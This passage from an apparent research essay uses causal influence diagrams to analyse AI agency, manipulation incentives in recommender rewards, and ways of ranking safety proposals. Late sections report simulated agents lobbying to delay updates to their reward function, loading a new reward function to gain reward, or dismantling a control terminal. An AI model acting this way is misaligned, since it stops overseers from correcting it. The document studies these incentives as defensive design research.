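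If the diagram treats the human's actions as the agent's own decisions, it cannot show the robot influencing the human, which is what a safety analyst most wants to ask about. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might separate the human and the robot by what each can remember. Another option is to give the reward that the robot's program computes and the human's satisfaction separate nodes. An experimenter could then change the robot's reward while holding the human's goal fixed. If only the robot's decision rule responded, the procedure would find two agents. But this works only if the two rewards are physically separate, and the formal game treats them as one variable.

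Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether the analyst includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room. So under this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

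### What language models would require

A language model complicates this distinction because it can adapt to what it reads without retraining. Suppose the model is told in its prompt that "left" and "right" have been swapped, and it swaps its moves. If the analyst treats the prompt as an observation, the model is following one fixed policy that covers both the normal and swapped meanings. If the analyst treats the prompt as part of the process that sets a policy for the task, the model has adapted and may count as an agent. The analyst has to choose between these descriptions before running the test.

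*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to moving the mouse's cheese. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7%. Swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to any measure of performance, so the model must have changed its route. This is good evidence that it was following the goal on the map. It is weaker evidence of agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because the model could see the new position, and a fixed rule of moving towards the goal square would produce the same behaviour. A stricter test would change what the moves do.

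Another of their experiments comes close to the test for terminal arrows. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same maps without a key.

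Since the key no longer affected anything else, Kenton and colleagues' procedure might label collecting it as one of the model's utilities. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had instead learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment can't distinguish a goal from a habit, because the proof assumes optimal play, which excludes such habits.

Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem, because an analyst who looks only at behaviour could take the resulting errors for a lack of interest in the goal. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, which it did with about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Intervening on the beliefs was harder than reading them, because edits to the model's internal activity changed its moves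 only when the researchers applied them to all layers at once.

A model may also have the ability to adapt but not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's actual performance with what its abilities should allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

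A model scores 3/4 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would produce one of 14 cm and its abilities would allow 18 cm. The researchers estimated those abilities by testing each part of a task separately. All the models they tested, from early 2025 or before, measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most fell short of a full score, and a prompt telling the model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. So a model that fails to respond to a changed environment may not have checked it carefully, and an experimenter should measure the model's effort before concluding that an arrow is missing.

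In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prefer a graded measure to a yes-or-no test. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain utility. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure avoids a difficulty in Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires the analyst to say in advance which variables are mechanisms.

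But the measure can't always distinguish an end from a means. If a decision affects its target only through an intermediate variable, the system can score at least as high for that variable as for the target. The measure also covers only the situations in which the analyst observes the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

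Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. An experimenter can answer each question by changing the cheese, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. This is a fair objection to the claim that an experiment reveals *the* goal of a system, but it matters less for a safety analysis, which usually concerns a named variable. An analyst doesn't need to settle every detail of a recommender's goal to test whether it adapts to how posts change opinions.

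Tests designed for policy use tend to measure something different. For example, FIT-Eval, a protocol that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes in a survey of criteria for agents, rates whether a system keeps a stable goal despite ambiguity or attempts to redirect it. It also rates foresight, meaning whether the system predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions in later decisions. Foresight is closer than goal stability to what Kenton and colleagues test. A frozen thermostat has a stable target, but it fails their test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects.

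None of these experiments can test the problematic arrow in the recommender example, because that arrow acts through training. Arghal and colleagues gave the model its goal in the prompt, as did Everitt and colleagues, who note that their results don't cover goals acquired through fine-tuning. To test for those goals, researchers must change the training conditions and train the model again.

For the confident answer, developers could collect two sets of ratings on the same answers. One group of raters would see only the answers, while the other would also see verified facts, so a confident tone would be less likely to persuade them. The developers would fit a reward model to each set of ratings and train a copy of the same language model against each reward model. If the copy trained on the first group's ratings wrote more confident errors, by a margin larger than the usual variation between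 training runs, it would have adapted to how easily raters are persuaded. The facts might also change the ratings in other ways, such as by making raters stricter about small mistakes. A third group could see equally detailed but irrelevant facts, to show how much of the gap came from giving raters more to read.

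## Ranking proposals across alternative diagrams

Developers usually have to choose between proposed designs, so they want to know which one gives an AI system less reason to manipulate people. Drawing one diagram for each proposal doesn't settle this. If the diagrams make different assumptions about users, a proposal can look safer just because its diagram leaves something out.

### What a fair comparison needs

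A fair comparison of proposals changes only the parts of the diagram that describe the proposal, such as what the system observes and what earns it reward. It keeps the parts that describe the world the same, such as how posts change opinions.

Each diagram should include every variable that matters to any of the proposals being ranked. Everitt and colleagues gave each safety framework they compared its own set of nodes. Only some of their diagrams have a node for the reward function, so an analyst can't use them as they stand to rank the frameworks on reward tampering. The diagrams of reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also use different nodes for what the person contributes, so an analyst would need to redraw them before ranking the two.

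The diagrams should also have the same level of detail. Merging variables can create false alarms, so a proposal drawn with a single "user state" node can look worse than one drawn with separate nodes for mood and interests.

The analyst also has to use one incentive concept throughout, because two concepts can rank the same designs in opposite orders. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attended, which affects their education and therefore their grades. If the model sees the school, the graph allows a response incentive on race, because a different race could lead to a different school and therefore a different prediction. Hiding the school from the model rules out this response incentive.

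But hiding the school also makes race useful to the model as evidence about the applicant's education. The model could then predict better by observing race, so race has value of information. If the model saw the school, also observing race would not improve its predictions. Hiding the school is therefore better by response incentives but worse by value of information. *Agent Incentives* ties response incentives more closely to fairness. It proves that there is a response incentive on race exactly when every optimal policy would treat some applicants differently if their race were different.

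The analyst should write down which diagrams are admissible before looking at the verdicts, because someone who did so afterwards could pick the diagrams that favour a preferred proposal. A diagram is admissible if it fits everything known about the system and makes assumptions that an informed person could defend.

### Dominance

Proposal P dominates proposal Q if P is at least as good in every admissible diagram and better in at least one. For a single incentive, let $v(P,G)$ be 0 if diagram $G$ rules out the incentive under P, and 1 if the incentive is possible. P dominates Q over a list of diagrams $\mathcal{G}$ when

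$$v(P,G)\le v(Q,G)\ \text{for every } G\in\mathcal{G}, \qquad v(P,G)<v(Q,G)\ \text{for some } G\in\mathcal{G}.$$

If P dominates Q, adding diagrams to the list can end the dominance but can't reverse it, because the diagram in which P is better stays on the list. Removing diagrams can produce a tie but can't make Q better in any that remain. But replacing one diagram with another can reverse the ranking, so two people may reach opposite conclusions if each person's list contains a diagram missing from the other's.

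For example, the counterfactual oracle dominates ordinary supervised learning because it is never worse and sometimes better. The two designs tie if the correct labels don't depend on the answers. But in an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system predicts share prices, and its labels may come from prices set after people have traded on its predictions. Supervised learning then has a path from the answer through the world to its reward, while the oracle has no such path as long as nobody reads the answers it is rewarded for. If those answers leak, both designs have the path and tie again.

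This ranking covers only the incentive to make predictions come true. It leaves out the oracle's main drawback, that it can learn only from answers nobody reads.

### Three ways to reward a recommender

Suppose a platform shows each user two posts in a session and considers three ways to reward its recommender:

- **Session clicks (A):** the recommender earns the real clicks on both posts.
- **Predicted clicks (B):** it earns the clicks that a separate user model predicts for the sequence of two posts.
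- **Own click (C):** each post earns only its own click, so the choice of the first post ignores the second click.

An outside analyst is unsure whether a post changes the user's opinion before the user decides whether to click on it or only after. The analyst is also unsure whether the platform trained its user model on ordinary click logs or in a way that keeps the effects of opinion change out of the predictions.

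The analyst asks whether changing the user's opinion is a means to reward. The test is whether the recommender might choose differently if the post it chose had a different effect on opinion. Suppose a user with their original opinion clicks on a tailored post with probability 0.6 and on a polarising post with probability 0.5. A polarising post hardens the user's opinion, and a user with a hardened opinion clicks on any post with probability 0.9.

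Each table entry gives the verdict, then the expected rewards for starting with a polarising post and for showing only tailored posts, in that order. For "own click", the numbers cover only the first post.

| Opinion shifts | User model | A: session clicks | B: predicted clicks | C: own click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the click | Independent of opinion change | Possible (1.4, 1.2) | Ruled out (1.1, 1.2) | Ruled out (0.5, 0.6) |
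| After the click | Trained on logs | Possible (1.4, 1.2) | Possible (1.4, 1.2) | Ruled out (0.5, 0.6) |
| Before the click | Independent of opinion change | Possible (1.8, 1.2) | Ruled out (1.1, 1.2) | Possible (0.9, 0.6) |
| Before the click | Trained on logs | Possible (1.8, 1.2) | Possible (1.8, 1.2) | Possible (0.9, 0.6) |

Rewarding session clicks leaves the incentive possible in every row, because the first post can always affect the second click through the user's opinion. Rewarding predicted clicks leaves it possible only when the user model has learned from logs that hardened users click more. Rewarding each post for its own click leaves it possible only when opinion shifts early enough to affect that click. The second and third proposals therefore both dominate the first, but neither dominates the other.

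The entries for log training rely on the mechanism test from Kenton and colleagues. The path condition would rule out the incentive under predicted clicks in all four rows. Both tests give the same verdicts for the other two proposals. An analyst who used only the path condition would therefore conclude that predicted clicks dominates own click and miss that log training makes the recommender polarise its users.

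Finding out either of the unknown facts is enough to rank the two proposals:

- If opinions shift only after the click, own click dominates, because it rules out the incentive with either user model.
- If opinions shift before the click, predicted clicks dominates, because it can still rule out the incentive and own click can't.
- If the user model is independent of opinion change, predicted clicks dominates.
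- If the platform trained the user model on logs, own click dominates.

The training is easier to check, since the platform should have a record of the data it used. Measuring when opinions shift would require an experiment on users.

The platform also chooses how to train the user model, so it could treat the independent and log-trained versions as separate proposals. Rewarding the independent model's predictions then dominates every other proposal. Own click comes next, and rewarding the log-trained model's predictions ties with session clicks.

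An independent model may be impossible to build, though, if opinions shift before the click, because every recorded click on a polarising post then comes from someone who has already reacted to it. If opinions shift after the click, the platform can train the model on the first post of each session, before anything in the session has changed the user's opinion. An analyst who decides that no independent model is possible when opinions shift before the click should remove the third row. Own click then dominates predicted clicks in the remaining three rows.

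The platform could also combine the proposals by rewarding each post only for the click that a user model predicts for that post alone, and training the model on first posts. This is close to the advice in *Agent Incentives* to predict clicks for posts offered individually. The incentive is then possible only in the last row, so the combination dominates both predicted clicks and own click. (If the analyst removes the third row, it only ties with own click.)

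### When neither proposal dominates

Dominance gives a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs of proposals unranked. An analyst who can't find out the missing facts could assign probabilities to the diagrams. Let $p$ be the probability that opinions shift before the click, and $q$ the probability that the platform trained its user model on logs. The chance that the incentive is possible is

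$$\text{session clicks: } 1, \qquad \text{predicted clicks: } q, \qquad \text{own click: } p.$$

Predicted clicks is the better choice if $q$ is smaller than $p$. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the two facts are related, because each proposal depends on only one of them. But the ranking is only as reliable as the probabilities, and people who disagree about how quickly opinions shift may reach opposite rankings. This comparison also treats every possible incentive as equally bad.

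Another option is to judge each proposal by its worst diagram. This suits a decision about whether to release a system, because a proposal passes only if every admissible diagram rules out the incentive. It is much less useful for ranking. In the last row of the table, the incentive is possible under all three proposals, so they tie. The rule can't separate predicted clicks from session clicks, although predicted clicks is never worse. An analyst should therefore discard dominated proposals before applying the rule.

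The analyst could instead report the results for every diagram and leave the ranking incomplete. Researchers in psychology and other fields do something similar when a result depends on how they analyse the data, such as which participants they exclude. In a multiverse analysis, they run the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A specification-curve analysis also sorts the estimates by size and shows which choices produced each one.

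The recommender table is a very small multiverse, with four specifications and three proposals. Ten yes-or-no modelling choices would produce 1,024 diagrams, which is too many to draw by hand but easy for a program to check. Grouping the results by modelling choice would let a reader see which choice changes the verdict and ignore any diagrams they find implausible. Sorting them by size wouldn't help, since each verdict has only two values.

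Counting the diagrams in which each proposal rules out the incentive is an unreliable way to rank proposals, because the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. In the table, predicted clicks and own click each rule out the incentive in two of four rows. If the analyst splits "after the click" into "within an hour" and "within a day", own click rules out the incentive in four of six rows and predicted clicks in three, although nobody has learned anything new. Dominance doesn't have this problem, because adding a near-copy of a diagram doesn't change any comparison.

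### What agreement between models can establish

A verdict that holds in every admissible diagram seems more trustworthy than one that holds in a single diagram. The classic argument for this kind of trust comes from Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins argued that a manageable model can't be as general, realistic and precise as scientists would like. He preferred to give up precision and use qualitative models, which predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Causal influence diagrams give up precision in a similar way.

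Qualitative models still contain artificial assumptions, so Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a conclusion that all the models support a robust theorem.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. Levins derived it from one model with two environments, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that tracks one gene with two variants. The models differ in how they represent both the environment and the species, so the result probably doesn't come from a single simplification.

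Levins also gave an example of a fragile result, that populations with a higher natural growth rate are smaller on average. Two models support it, the standard equation for growth with limited resources and a model with many species of predators and prey. Levins traced their agreement to a shared assumption that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may not be true of real species. Adding predation from outside to the standard equation can reverse the result.

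Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more general objection in 1993. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reports their argument that a result on which several models agree is certain to be true only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result.

Diagrams in a list often share assumptions, because one analyst usually draws them all from the same template. This is a serious problem if a shared assumption is wrong. For example, every row of the recommender table assumes that nothing selects recommenders for their clicks over a long period. If the platform does select them this way, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is possible under own click in every row. None of the four diagrams would reveal that own click then ties with session clicks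 and that predicted clicks dominates it.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that a misleading comparison with measuring instruments makes it seem that agreement between many models would be a remarkable coincidence if their shared result were false. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, the person's weight explains the agreement, because it causes each reading. A fact about the world doesn't cause models to reach a conclusion in this way. Even for scales, inferring the person's weight from the agreement assumes that the scales don't all share the same error.

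Weisberg accepts Orzack and Sober's logic for arbitrary sets of models but argues that finding agreement is only the first step of robustness analysis. The modeller must then find the structure that produces the shared result, state the connection between the two as a conditional claim about the world, and test what would make that connection fail.

Weisberg's example is the effect of a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

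$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}.$$

The pesticide lowers the prey's growth rate $r$ and raises the predators' death rate $m$, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. This remains true when the model limits how many prey the environment can support or how much predators can eat. Other features of the simple model, such as its endless regular cycles, disappear when the environment limits the prey. The robust theorem is that the pesticide helps the prey if, other things being equal, the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.

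According to Weisberg, agreement between the models identifies this theorem but doesn't confirm it. Confidence in the theorem comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations. To apply it to a particular lake, an ecologist must also show that the populations there control each other as the theorem describes and that nothing else overrides the effect.

The recommender table contains a claim of the same form. If the user model's predictions don't reflect opinion change, rewarding predicted clicks creates no incentive to change opinions, whether opinions shift before or after the click. This claim is supported by reasoning about the graph, not by the agreement between two rows. The analyst has to investigate whether the condition holds for the real user model. Weisberg's reply gives less support here than in ecology, because researchers have tested causal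 influence diagrams against the behaviour of only a few trained systems.

Harris also considers the possibility that models agree because they are all special cases of a more general model with the same result. For control incentives, the graph with every doubtful arrow can serve as the general model, because if it rules out an incentive, so does every graph with fewer of those arrows. The analyst can then focus on whether some real arrow is missing from every graph.

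### Weak and strong incentives look alike

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its graphical results can't compare the strengths of different incentives. This can make dominance favour the wrong proposal.

Suppose the platform has built an independent user model, so only the rows with that model remain. It considers a mixed reward of 99% predicted clicks and 1% real session clicks. The real clicks create a path from opinion to reward, so the incentive is possible in both remaining rows. Own click rules out the incentive in one of those rows, so it dominates the mixed reward.

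The numbers point the other way. If opinions shift before the click, a recommender with the mixed reward earns

$$0.99 \times 1.1 + 0.01 \times 1.8 = 1.107$$

by starting with a polarising post, and 1.2 by showing only tailored posts. If opinions shift afterwards, the polarising post earns 1.103. The recommender shows tailored posts in both cases. A recommender that earns only each post's own click shows a polarising post whenever opinions shift before the click, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. The dominated proposal behaves better.

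An analyst can sometimes correct this without knowing much about users. A user can click at most twice in a session, so changing the user's opinion can add at most $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$ to the mixed reward. Starting with a polarising post lowers the part from predicted clicks by about 0.1, so polarising the user can never increase the mixed reward overall. Limits on how many people a doubtful arrow affects, like those Duarte uses, can tighten such bounds.

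The analyst could then define dominance by the size of the incentive instead of by a yes-or-no verdict. But rewards from different proposals may not be on the same scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the gain from changing opinions 100 times larger without changing what the recommender does. The analyst could compare proposals more fairly by measuring this gain relative to what the recommender gives up to obtain it, or by measuring how often the recommender would choose a polarising post.

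### One diagram for two agents

Some proposals differ in ways the graph doesn't show. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. A baseline agent collects reward from whichever function is loaded, so it may gain by influencing what people load and when.

Holtman's safety layer compensates the agent whenever people change the function. The payment is

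$$V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}},$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the future reward that an agent pursuing the old function would expect, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the same quantity for the new function. If these are 100 and 60, the agent receives 40 and expects a total of 100 whether or not people make the change. It has nothing to gain by preventing the update.

Holtman compared the agents in a simulated car factory. The original reward function values a petrol car twice as much as an electric one, but people later decide to load a function that penalises petrol cars. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the update. The agent with the safety layer never lobbied, while the baseline agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect and, with enough influence, prevented the update altogether.

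Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the safety layer and found that it fitted the baseline agent equally well. The compensation changes the formula for the reward, but the reward still depends on the same nodes. Any graphical criterion must therefore give both agents the same verdicts. Adding more diagrams of this kind to the list wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because each new diagram would also fit both.

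A further simulation shows that even a single agent's behaviour can depend on the numbers chosen. If the factory keeps building petrol cars after the update, people now conclude that it is faulty and disable its petrol equipment. The agent with the safety layer would switch to electric cars, but it plans as though its reward function will never change. It therefore expects people to disable the equipment after the update, and may lobby to delay both. Holtman found that it lobbied when its influence was between 0.4 and 0.8 on the simulation's scale, but not at the lower or higher values tested.

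*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams to address the limits of a single one. The learning-world diagram shows the agent acting in its real environment and recording what happens, while the planning-world diagram shows the imagined future in which the agent works out its best action. The agent then takes that action in the real environment. Designers can deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

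Holtman compares two agents that make paperclips and have the same learning-world diagram. In the current step, each can either make 10 paperclips or load a new reward function that returns $10^{10000}$ at the next step. The unsafe agent's planning world scores each step with the function loaded at that step, so the agent loads the new one. The safer agent's planning world scores every step with the function loaded at the start. Loading a new function would then mean giving up 10 paperclips for no gain, so the agent makes paperclips.

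The path condition now distinguishes the agents. The unsafe agent's planning world has a path from its action through the later signal from the terminal to its reward, which is missing from the safer agent's planning world. Holtman reports that the safer agent chooses the same actions as the earlier agent with the safety layer, so the new diagrams show an advantage that the old diagram couldn't.

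Everitt and colleagues had already drawn a similar agent, which judges its plans by its current reward function, in a single diagram that is in effect a planning world. The learning-world diagram also shows what happens when the plan's assumptions are false. In another of Holtman's simulations, for example, the agent stopped making cars just before the update to build extra petrol equipment, which it never used.

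The ranking of the two paperclip agents also depends on which variable the analyst examines. The safer agent has no reason to control the signal from the terminal, but it might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal. Without such measures, the safer agent is better with respect to the signal but not the hardware.

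Using two diagrams would also help with the predicted-clicks recommender. Its planning world is the same however the user model is trained, but the learning worlds differ. With log training, posts change opinions, which affect the clicks the user model learns from. With an independent model, either opinion changes don't reach the training data or the training removes their effects. An analyst comparing the two versions should check what the user model learns from as well as what the recommender optimises.
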